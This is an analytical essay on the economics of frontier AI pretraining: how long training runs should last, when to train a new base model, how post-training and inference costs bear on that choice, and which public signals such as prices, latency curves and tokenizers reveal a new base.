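Most improvements probably don't work that way. Better data introduced in the sixth month makes the sixth month's training more efficient, but does nothing for the first five. Let a be the rate for gains that the developer can adopt mid-run and k the rate for everything that it has to wait for. If adopted gains help only the compute that comes after them, the best length is

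L = ln(1 + a/k)/a

With a = 0.55 and k = 0.85, this gives 10.9 months. The table shows both versions for other shares, in months:

| Share of algorithmic progress adopted mid-run | Gains lift the whole run | Gains lift only later training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Half | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| Two thirds | 18.0 | 12.2 |
| All | 40.0 | 16.8 |

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributed two thirds of progress to better data. That share is a natural guess for how much progress a developer can adopt mid-run, though it is optimistic if a model benefits more from good data early in training. The second column of lengths is closer to how pretraining works, so a reasonable limit is around 9 to 12 months with a fixed budget, and less with a growing one.

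Progress also comes in jumps, which the smooth growth rates hide. Suppose a developer has completed a fraction f of a run when it discovers a recipe P times as efficient, and the unfinished model can't use any of it. If it starts again with the time that remains, it gets (1 − f)P instead of 1, so it should abandon the run when

P > 1/(1 − f)

To justify abandoning a run halfway through, a new recipe has to be more than twice as efficient, and three quarters of the way through it has to be more than four times as efficient. Ordinary progress of 3x a year won't produce such gains during a run of a few months, but a recipe like Magic's, which matched DeepSeek's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, would justify abandoning a run that was 90% complete. Sevilla and colleagues point out that this kind of uncertainty favours shorter runs, because a developer that doesn't know what is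 coming should avoid tying up its chips for long.

### How long real runs take

The 2025 update predicted that frontier runs, lengthening by 1.4x a year, would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, a frontier run in December 2026 should take between seven and eight months. The longest trend line in the world is no use if the latest points have left it, and the lengths that Epoch AI has collected for individual models suggest that they have:

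| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Nearly all the increase in training time came before GPT-4. If runs had kept getting 1.4x longer each year after that, Grok 3 would have taken about six months to train instead of three. Some runs in the same collection took longer than Grok 3's, such as Falcon-180B at 180 days and EXAONE 4.0 at 133, but each used around a hundredth of its compute. Their developers presumably had fewer chips and trained for longer to compensate.

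Newer figures are scarce. In November 2026, gw wrote that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. Microsoft AI's run of about three weeks for MAI-Base-1 is better documented, but that model is much smaller than the largest ones. So May 2027 is probably too early for runs to reach the limit. If run length grows 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it reaches the limit in April 2028. At 1.2x a year, Epoch AI's slower trend for all notable models since 2010, it reaches the limit at the end of 2030.

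Training compute kept growing while run lengths stayed flat. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase of 4.3x a year, in slightly less time. Developers achieved this with more and faster chips. They could still triple a run's compute by training for nine months on the same cluster, but as far as outsiders can tell, they haven't. This suggests that something other than effective compute determines how long they train.

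*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme in which Epoch AI researchers worked with Harvard students, looked for signs that developers make the trade-off. Of the 746 training runs it took from Epoch AI's datasets, most had no recorded length, and only 95 had enough information for most of the tests. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months. This exceeded only the shortest limit, 5.4 months, which accounted for growth in chips, algorithms and budgets and used an updated estimate of algorithmic progress.

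The evidence supports the limits better than the reasoning behind them. If developers delayed training to get better chips, they would use recent ones, but the chips in the average run were 2.54 years old and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Shorter runs should also have used better chips than longer runs in the same year, but the post found no such relationship in any year except 2016, for which it had four runs. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said researchers could not plan around hardware and software progress in this way because it was too hard to predict.

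The post gives two good reasons for the mismatch. First, new chips arrive every one or two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. Second, a developer still owns its chips when the run ends and can use them for the next training run or for serving customers, so buying many chips for a short run wastes much less money than it does in the model.

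The post reports more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confidence that this would remain true. Based on the longest run in the data, it suggests about six months as a rough limit on run length until 2030. The evidence about frontier developers is weaker than those confidence levels suggest. The post also reports tests on larger runs, but it counts any run above 10²⁰ FLOP as large, and Grok 4 used about five million times that. An academic group using old chips may have had no choice, whereas OpenAI or Google DeepMind can plan a purchase and a run together.

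In a reply to the post, Sevilla said the argument still gives a convincing upper limit, but other considerations matter too. In Sevilla's understanding, developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying its release. Sevilla still expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding while chips and algorithms improved at their recent rates. The argument is best used as an upper limit. It makes a single run of 18 months very unlikely, but it can't predict whether a developer will choose three months or seven.

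Developers also can't keep runs short indefinitely by adding chips. With more chips, more data has to move between them every second, and eventually they spend more time waiting for data than computing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest runs have stayed on trend and reached 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, another ten months of growth at 5x a year would bring them to that threshold. Developers would then need better chips and networks, or longer runs.

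Subtracting the run length from the expected finishing date gives the starting date. If a developer finishes pretraining on 1 June 2027, a three-month run would have started on 1 March 2027, and a run at the 8.6-month limit would have started in mid-September 2026. Based on recent runs, a date much closer to March is more likely.

### When research speeds up

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best run length, since L = 1/g. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that extra labour from AI systems has already made AI research about twice as fast. If that doubled the exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, from 3x a year to 9x, the best run length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. This could also be a sign of faster algorithmic progress,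 but there are other possible explanations.

Developers that already train for three months wouldn't have to change much. Three months is the best length when g is 4, which requires algorithmic efficiency to grow about 40x a year. Until growth reaches that rate, faster progress mainly removes the reason for longer runs.

Deciding how long to wait becomes harder if AI systems take over AI research completely. Better algorithms would then produce better AI researchers, which would find better algorithms faster, and progress might accelerate without extra chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that the AI researchers don't improve until someone trains a new model, which takes months. Tom Davidson examined this objection in a 2025 note for the research organisation Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence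 Explosion?*, and described his methods as rough.

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times algorithmic efficiency has to double before the pace of progress doubles. The median estimate is about five times, but the number could be as low as two or more than ten. That estimate doesn't account for retraining. If each generation requires a period of research followed by a training run, the developer has to halve the length of both to double the pace. It can halve the run by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

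Retraining causes a longer delay when progress feeds back on itself more strongly. If one doubling of efficiency would double the pace of progress without retraining, it takes two with retraining. The calculation assumes that developers can shorten a run by spreading it over enough chips, and that research and training alternate. In practice, researchers keep working while a model trains, which should reduce the delay.

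Davidson then built a toy model that gives a much longer delay. It begins just after AI systems have automated research, with an AI model trained for 100 days on 10²⁹ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version without retraining, the AI systems benefit from each discovery immediately. In the version with retraining, half of the compute goes to research and half to further training, and the AI systems improve only as their total effective training compute grows.

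At first that total hardly changes, because a few weeks of training add little to a 100-day run. It reaches 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. In the equations, capability eventually becomes infinite, though real systems would reach some other limit first. The next table shows how many months this takes in each version. The first column is the number of doublings needed to double the pace without retraining.

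| Doublings needed | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day run | With retraining, after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day initial run, retraining makes the process about three times as long. With a 30-day initial run, the process becomes about twice as long in the first two cases and 2.5 times as long in the last.

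The 20% and threefold delays differ because they assume different run lengths when automation happens. In the first calculation, developers have been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so runs are already short when the fastest period begins. In the toy model, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while runs still take 100 days. At one doubling a month, algorithms improve about tenfold during such a run, so the finished model is badly out of date.

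The run-length model supports the idea that developers would shorten their runs. When g doubles, L halves, as Davidson assumes. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every month, the best run takes about 42 days, and a 100-day run ending on the same date gets only 61% as much effective compute. A developer that saw the acceleration coming would therefore have good reason to shorten its runs. But current runs are already shorter than the limit, so developers might not shorten them further until progress was several times faster than it is now. In that case, the transition could look more like the toy model.

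Davidson concludes that such an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or developers get large gains from better post-training and more efficient inference.

Retraining in the toy model builds on earlier runs instead of starting from scratch. New compute adds to the total from those runs at the full efficiency of the latest algorithms, as if a developer could keep its old weights and still use every discovery. In Barnett's terms, the transferable share is 1. A developer that had to start from random weights would get nothing from a new run until the new model overtook the old one, so the delay could be more than threefold. However, some of the delay in the toy model comes from halving the compute for research when retraining is included, rather than from waiting for a run to finish.

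## What a new base model costs and what it saves

The comparisons so far have been between pretraining a new model and further pretraining the old one. A developer can also spend its compute on post-training, which since late 2024 has often been a cheaper way to improve a model. A new base model also brings costs beyond its training run, mainly for experiments and for repeating post-training. But if the new model is cheaper to run, it saves money on every query.

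### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the returns on post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling the post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute.

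Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match the original model's performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The figures are illustrative, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

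OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks the methods weren't ready for a model of that size. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and a large supply of good problems, and a larger model takes more time and compute to attempt each problem. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. It therefore applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model.

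This is a reconstruction by outsiders, but it fits what other developers did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, so a developer that can afford a much larger run doesn't necessarily start one.

### The same loss and a higher score

OpenAI's published log-perplexities give a more direct comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures:

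| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The public index gives similar scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* lists the model at 128, and Epoch AI scores o1 at about 143 and o3 at 147.

GPT-4.5 had a much better base than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. The extra reinforcement learning probably took little compute at first, since Epoch AI says o1 improved on GPT-4o without much more training compute. OpenAI then used about ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for its earlier reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

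A better base can still be useful despite these comparisons. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so its score is weak evidence of how well a model of its size could have done with o3's post-training.

### When reinforcement learning becomes too expensive

Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started with so little of it. Microsoft AI designed its own system for log-linear gains, where each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to total training compute. The same increase multiplies the total by 1.8 if reinforcement learning starts at 10% of pretraining compute, and by 5.5 if it starts at 100%.

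Developers can quickly scale reinforcement learning past the stage when it uses little compute compared with pretraining. At one estimated growth rate, 10x every four months, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach the limits of total training compute within perhaps a year of o3, after which its growth would slow to about 4x a year. For this reason, Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5.

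Estimates of how much extra compute improves a model differ. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark charts to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference, the computing used when a model answers a query. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, whereas 100 times as much inference typically raises such scores from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that matching the benefit of 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. From this and other rough estimates, Ord guesses that matching the benefit of 100 times as much pretraining would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

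Either exchange rate can be turned into a rule for when a new base is the better purchase. Let the old model's pretraining compute be 1 and its reinforcement learning compute be ρ. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten takes another 9ρ. Suppose that m times as much pretraining would give the same improvement. If methods have become e times as efficient, that pretraining takes m/e, and the developer also has to spend ρ to repeat the old reinforcement learning on the new base. The new base is cheaper when 9ρ is greater than m/e + ρ, or

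ρ > m/(8e)

Epoch AI treats multiplying pretraining compute and multiplying reinforcement learning compute by the same factor as about equally useful, so m is 10. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled since the old run, a new base takes less compute than continuing with the old one once reinforcement learning uses more than 42% as much compute as pretraining. With Ord's exchange rate, m is only 2.2 (the cube root of ten), and the threshold falls to 9%.

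The gap between 9% and 42% matters less than it seems, because a single tenfold increase would take a developer from one to the other. But both rates come from early reasoning models and a few benchmarks. Better graders and problems could make reinforcement learning more productive and raise the threshold. The rule also assumes that reinforcement learning costs no more on the new base than on the old one, which would be wrong for a much larger base.

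### Scher's argument for frequent new bases

Reinforcement learning also makes models more expensive to use, because it teaches them to write long chains of thought. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model. A developer trains a model once but pays for inference on every query, so a base model that costs less per token becomes more valuable as outputs get longer.

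Aaron Scher, a researcher in AI governance, argues that these savings could justify training a new base model every two to six months. Scher starts from the falling price of running a model at a given level of capability, which may drop tenfold a year, or by half every 3.6 months. A near-frontier training run costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the leading developers spend billions a year on inference, so even a modest reduction in inference costs could pay for a run.

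Scher describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI considers training a new base for GPT-5.1, knowing that GPT-5.2 will replace it a month later. If OpenAI spends $6 billion a year on inference and half of that goes to GPT-5, serving the model costs $250 million a month. A new base that is smaller and handles long passages more efficiently might be 40% cheaper to run, which would reduce the monthly cost by $100 million, to $150 million. The new base would then pay for itself within the month if it cost less than $100 million to develop.

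The 40% figure depends on how fast inference costs fall. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5. Over that time, costs would fall 46% at a rate of 10x a year, but only 25% at 3x a year, which Scher also considers reasonable. A 25% fall would save $63 million a month.

Scher's range for the cost of a run has held up well. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. This includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), although a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more. Renting chips for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $120 million to $560 million at the prices and chip efficiencies that Epoch AI assumed for two Chinese developers. Anthropic probably pays less per operation because it can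 use newer chips.

Scher has low confidence in the overall conclusion, and there are good reasons for doubt about both the savings and the costs.

### Savings that don't need a new base

The falling price of inference measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and a developer can often lower that cost without training a new base model. Better post-training can bring a small model up to the level of a larger one, as in Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5. The developer still needs a small model to start from, but it may already have one. If it pretrains models in several sizes about once a year, it can pick one of these, update the model's knowledge with mid-training, and apply its latest post-training.

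New servers can also reduce costs. In 2025 and 2026, developers moved from servers with eight Nvidia chips to racks that connect many more chips and give them much more shared memory. These racks run large models efficiently and make smaller ones cheaper to serve. Old and new base models both get this benefit, but only once per hardware generation.

Some savings do require a new base, such as those from a more efficient attention design or a better layout of experts. We don't know what share of the fall in inference costs comes from such changes. If it were half on a log scale, a fall of 10x a year would count as only 3.2x a year in Scher's argument, and a fall of 3x as 1.7x.

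### Redoing the work on the old base

A finished product combines a base model with many small adjustments made in mid-training and post-training, all tested on that base. When the developer switches to a new base, it has to repeat much of this work, and some behaviours that used to be reliable will get worse. Finding and fixing these regressions takes time, even if the new base predicts text better.

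The repeated training can be expensive. Ord notes that a chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Repeating reinforcement learning on that scale would roughly double the compute needed for a new base. But a base that is cheaper to run makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because generating answers takes most of the compute. A base that was 40% cheaper to run would have cut the cost of Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job by about a third.

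Selection also favors the old base. Its developer kept it because it turned out well, perhaps after several disappointing runs, while a new run may fall short of what small experiments suggested. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year but the new recipe works only half as well as expected at full scale. With equal training compute, the new base would be only 1.1 times as good, in effective compute, as one from nine months ago. It would be 2.6 times as good as one from 18 months ago, so a developer that waits longer can tolerate a larger shortfall.

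Some runs fail. gw says it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before 2026. If one run in three fails and the developer has to repeat it in full, the expected cost of a successful run rises by half. The developer also has to pay staff to investigate the failure, which leaves them less time for the models that customers already use. Switching to a new base may even cost more in staff than in compute, though no developer has published a comparison.

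### Experiments before the run

Developers also have to find out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of producing released models with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
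| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs include post-training. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate what the companies' training runs cost. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of the company's training cost. Without its video models, the final runs' share of its R&D spending would be about 12%.

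Experiments can easily cost more than the final training run, even if each one is small. Suppose a developer tests every proposed change on three models, using 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the compute planned for the final run. Each change then takes 1.11% of that compute, and 90 changes take as much as the run itself. Most changes won't work, and those that do need further tests in combination. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs and gaps between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

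A company that is catching up might be able to skip some of these experiments by copying methods that already work. Denain and Wu suggest this as a reason for MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

### The break-even point with these costs included

If final training runs are 9.6% of R&D compute spending, a $100 million run accompanies about $940 million of other R&D compute spending. Counting all of that toward the new base model would bring its cost to $1.04 billion. At Scher's figure of $100 million saved per month, the model would take more than ten months to pay for itself, compared with one month if only the final run is counted.

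Counting all of a developer's research as part of the cost of a new base overstates that cost, because the developer also uses the research for other models and would do much of it anyway. Scher leaves out shared research for this reason. But a company that trained new bases more often would have to pay for at least some additional experiments each time, so the true cost is between $100 million and $1.04 billion.

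A developer planning a series of new bases has to balance this cost against the expense of running outdated ones. Let K be the cost of a new base and S the monthly cost of serving customers with the most efficient base available. If running costs fall at a monthly rate k, a base that is t months old costs S·e^(kt) a month to serve. Replacing it every T months gives the lowest average cost when

e^(kT)·(kT − 1) + 1 = kK/S

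For short intervals, this is close to T = √(2K/(kS)), so a base that costs four times as much should last about twice as long. The table gives the best interval in months, calculated from the full equation with S at $250 million a month. The middle row counts a little over two fifths of the other research as part of the new base's cost. In the last two columns, only half of the fall in running costs, measured on a log scale, requires a new base.

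| Cost of a new base | Costs fall 10x a year | Costs fall 3x a year | 10x a year, half from new bases | 3x a year, half from new bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| $500 million | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| $1.04 billion | 4.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 11.3 |

Scher's range of two to six months covers most of the first two rows. The slower rates of saving and higher costs, which seem more realistic, give intervals of about five to eleven months. Including staff time and failed runs would lengthen these. Growth in the industry doesn't change the result much, because the interval depends on the ratio of K to S, and both have been rising. The ratio varies a lot between companies, though. With a new base costing $500 million and running costs falling 3x a year, a developer with a tenth of the customers should wait about 14 months instead of 5.6.

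The table counts only the money saved on inference. A developer that wants a more capable model can instead add switching costs to the earlier break-even rule, which compared a restart with continued pretraining. Let s be the share of the new compute budget that a restart uses up on experiments and repairs that continuing would avoid. Only the rest goes into the new model, so the rule becomes

(1 − s − β)Pc > 1

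β is still the transferable share, P is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and c is the new budget relative to the old one. The next table gives the break-even date in months, assuming efficiency and budget each grow 3x a year. In the last column, β falls over time because the old model can use only the gains from data.

| Budget used up by switching (s) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β falls over time |
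|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 25% | 8 | Never | 13 |
| 50% | Never | Never | 24 |

With β at 0.8, a restart is never worthwhile if switching uses up 25% of the budget, because continuing with the old model captures 80% of the value of the whole budget and a restart can use only 75% of it. Developers do restart, so either they lose less than this by switching or their old models fall behind as methods improve. The second is likely at least part of the explanation, since architectures keep changing.

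No developer has published a figure for s. It is probably much lower than the 90% of R&D spending that goes to things other than final training runs, because experiments on data and reinforcement learning can improve the old model too. Continued pretraining also requires repeating some post-training, so only the extra work that a new base requires counts toward s.

Savings on inference can offset part of the switching cost. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025. In Scher's example, a new base model cuts the compute needed for half of the serving by 40%, which frees compute equal to 20% of the R&D budget. That would cover a switching cost of 20% if the saving lasted as long as the budget period. But the compute is freed only after the new model is in use, so the developer still has to find chips for the training run.

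## What outsiders can see

No developer publishes its transferable share or its switching costs, so outsiders can't calculate when it should restart and can only look for signs that it has. Some signs appear before a release, while a forecast is still useful. Others appear at or after the release and can only confirm that a run happened, but they help show how often a developer trains a new base model.

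A sign is strong evidence of a new pretraining run if it usually accompanies one and rarely appears otherwise. Most public signs have several other common causes.

### Data centres and chips

A larger training run needs more chips, so a developer that opens a much bigger data centre may be about to start such a run. Big sites take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Epoch AI has charted the growth of the largest sites through 2028.

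Data centre records are most useful for ruling out dates. An Nvidia H100 has a nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the long-run trend implies for December 2026, would need about 1.6 million H100s for three months. A developer whose largest site has half that capacity would have to train for six months, link several sites or accept a smaller run.

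Having the capacity for a training run is only weak evidence that a developer will start one soon. On the same assumptions, a run as large as Grok 4's would need about 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could start such a run in any month without opening a new site. It could also use a new site entirely for experiments, reinforcement learning or answering customers' queries.

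Chip deliveries are harder still to connect to a particular run. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Google also uses TPUs to serve its own products and rents them to other companies. New chips that seem to be meant for pretraining can also arrive after it is done, since a developer may train a large model on old chips and hold it back until it has servers that can run it at a reasonable price.

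A developer can also free up chips by closing or restricting another product. This drives away customers, so the developer must need the chips for something important, but that could equally be a product launch or more reinforcement learning. Usage limits are especially weak evidence, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Closures and restrictions are stronger evidence of very large training runs. If OpenAI's fleet has kept growing fourfold a year, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about a quarter of it for three months, and the company might well have to take chips from something else.

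### Statements and code names

Executives sometimes say that their company is training a model, but "training" can refer to any stage. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke about training under way at a data centre in Abilene, Texas. The following month, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that the work there was reinforcement learning. Anyone who took Altman's remark to mean that pretraining had just begun would have been wrong about the stage, and would probably have dated the start of pretraining several months too late.

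A statement is much stronger evidence of a new training run if it refers specifically to pretraining or a new base model, but some developers call a model a new base after continued pretraining. Executives also have reasons to sound ambitious, such as attracting investors and staff. Silence is weak evidence against a new run, since developers rarely announce one when it starts.

Press reports of a code name suggest that a project is far enough along for many employees to know about it. They are fairly good evidence of a release within months, but poor evidence of what the company has built. In early 2026, rumours spread of an OpenAI model called Spud. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI training and hardware, suspected it was as large as Anthropic's Mythos, which is a class above Anthropic's Opus models. Spud turned out to be GPT-5.5, and Nesov concluded from its price that it was probably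 the size of Opus.

### Price

A model with more active parameters usually costs more to run, so its price is some evidence of its size. If a model is clearly larger or smaller than its predecessor, it probably has a different base model, because developers rarely enlarge a trained network.

OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, twice the price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7. Nesov inferred that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were probably in the same size class. He also concluded that OpenAI probably didn't have a Mythos-sized model, because the Spud rumours had been the main reason to suspect that it did. He allowed that OpenAI might have kept one secret.

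Inferring the models' relative size from their prices assumes that the two companies have similar profit margins. If each company's margin is somewhere between 40% and 70% of the price, a million output tokens cost OpenAI between $9 and $18 to produce, and Anthropic between $7.50 and $15. GPT-5.5 could then cost from 0.6 to 2.4 times as much to run as Opus 4.7, and that range is too wide to establish that the two models are the same size.

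The companies also divide text into tokens differently. If Anthropic's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens from the same text, the difference in output prices would disappear. List prices can leave out surcharges too. Epoch AI notes that for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models cost twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output, while Claude models cost the same per token at any length.

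Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems, but the company's prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. New servers and better software make the same network cheaper to run. OpenAI describes its work on inference as a continuous loop that lowers delays and costs. A chip shortage raises costs, and Epoch AI expected one to raise the price of the most capable models.

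Even a correct estimate of a model's size doesn't show when it was pretrained. Nesov thought that GPT-5.5 was very likely similar in size to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier, and might come from the same pretraining run. By this account, OpenAI lacked the hardware to give such a large model extensive reinforcement learning until about late 2025. The two models' similar log-perplexity is consistent with a shared run, but also with a new run of about the same quality. Price is therefore moderate evidence of a change in size, but weak evidence that the developer recently trained a new model from scratch.

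### Speed

How fast a model produces text depends on its size, the servers, and how many customers share them, so a change in average speed is about as ambiguous as a change in price. Measuring how the delay grows with prompt length is more informative, because this growth depends partly on the network's attention design, which is hard to change in a trained model.

Epoch AI sent models prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, asked for a one-word reply, and timed how long the reply took to begin. It then fitted the curve

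delay = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. With standard attention, computation grows with the square of the length, so γ is large. For GPT-5.6 Sol, γ was 10.4. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was indistinguishable from zero, so Anthropic had probably chosen a more economical form of attention.

The same test can compare successive models. GPT-6 Sol's curve closely followed that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol's was different:

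| Measurement | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at about 50,000 tokens | 1.32 seconds | 2.34 seconds |
| Delay at about 850,000 tokens | 17.43 seconds | 15.14 seconds |
| Quadratic coefficient (γ) | 11.70 | 4.77 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was slower on short prompts and faster on long ones. Faster chips alone would have shortened both delays, so the pattern suggests a different attention design and perhaps a new base model. But OpenAI might have got a similar pattern by spreading each prompt over more chips, which adds a coordination delay but speeds up the heaviest computation. Queues also add noise, which Epoch AI reduced by starting every prompt with the same stored passage. This cut the typical variation for Sonnet 5 at 100,000 tokens from 0.32 seconds to 0.14.

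A changed curve is moderate evidence of a new base, but an unchanged curve is weaker evidence that the developer kept the old one, because a developer can train a new network with the same design.

### Knowledge cutoff and tokenizer

Developers normally include recent text when they pretrain a new model, so a new base model usually has a later knowledge cutoff. Continued pretraining also moves the cutoff later and uses much less compute, so a later cutoff is only weak evidence that a model was trained from scratch. An unchanged cutoff is stronger evidence that it was not, because few developers would pay for a new run and leave out a year of text. A developer might still do so if, for example, it trained a smaller model on a corpus it had prepared for a larger one.

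Developers sometimes announce a model's training data cutoff, and outsiders can estimate it by asking the model about dated events with web search switched off. This gives only an approximate date, because people go on writing about an event for years, so any model's training data contains less about the last few months before the cutoff than about earlier periods.

A new tokenizer is much stronger evidence of a new base model, since a trained model's tokenizer is hard to replace. Outsiders can often detect a change without seeing the tokenizer, because developers bill by the token and report the count for each request. If the same text produces a different count, the tokenizer has probably changed. Developers may add a few special tokens to an old tokenizer, so the test should use ordinary text.

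An unchanged tokenizer, by contrast, shows very little about whether a model was trained from scratch, because several base models, including models of different sizes, can use the same one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared a tokenizer, and Epoch AI found that its prompts had the same token counts in Sonnet 5 as in Opus 5.

### Glitch tokens

When two models share a tokenizer, their behaviour on rare tokens may still distinguish them. A developer builds a tokenizer by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together in a sample of text. A username or scrap of code that appears thousands of times in the sample can become a single token. The developer then trains the model on different text, which may contain that string only a few times or not at all.

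Training adjusts the numbers that represent a token when that token appears in the training data. If it almost never appears, its numbers stay close to their random starting values, and the model hasn't learned what the token stands for. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls such tokens under-trained. Others call them glitch tokens, because they can cause a model to give very odd answers.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Asked about the game studio "Nitrome", the model processed the name as two familiar tokens and answered sensibly. When the researchers deleted the space before the name, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model discussed curry instead.

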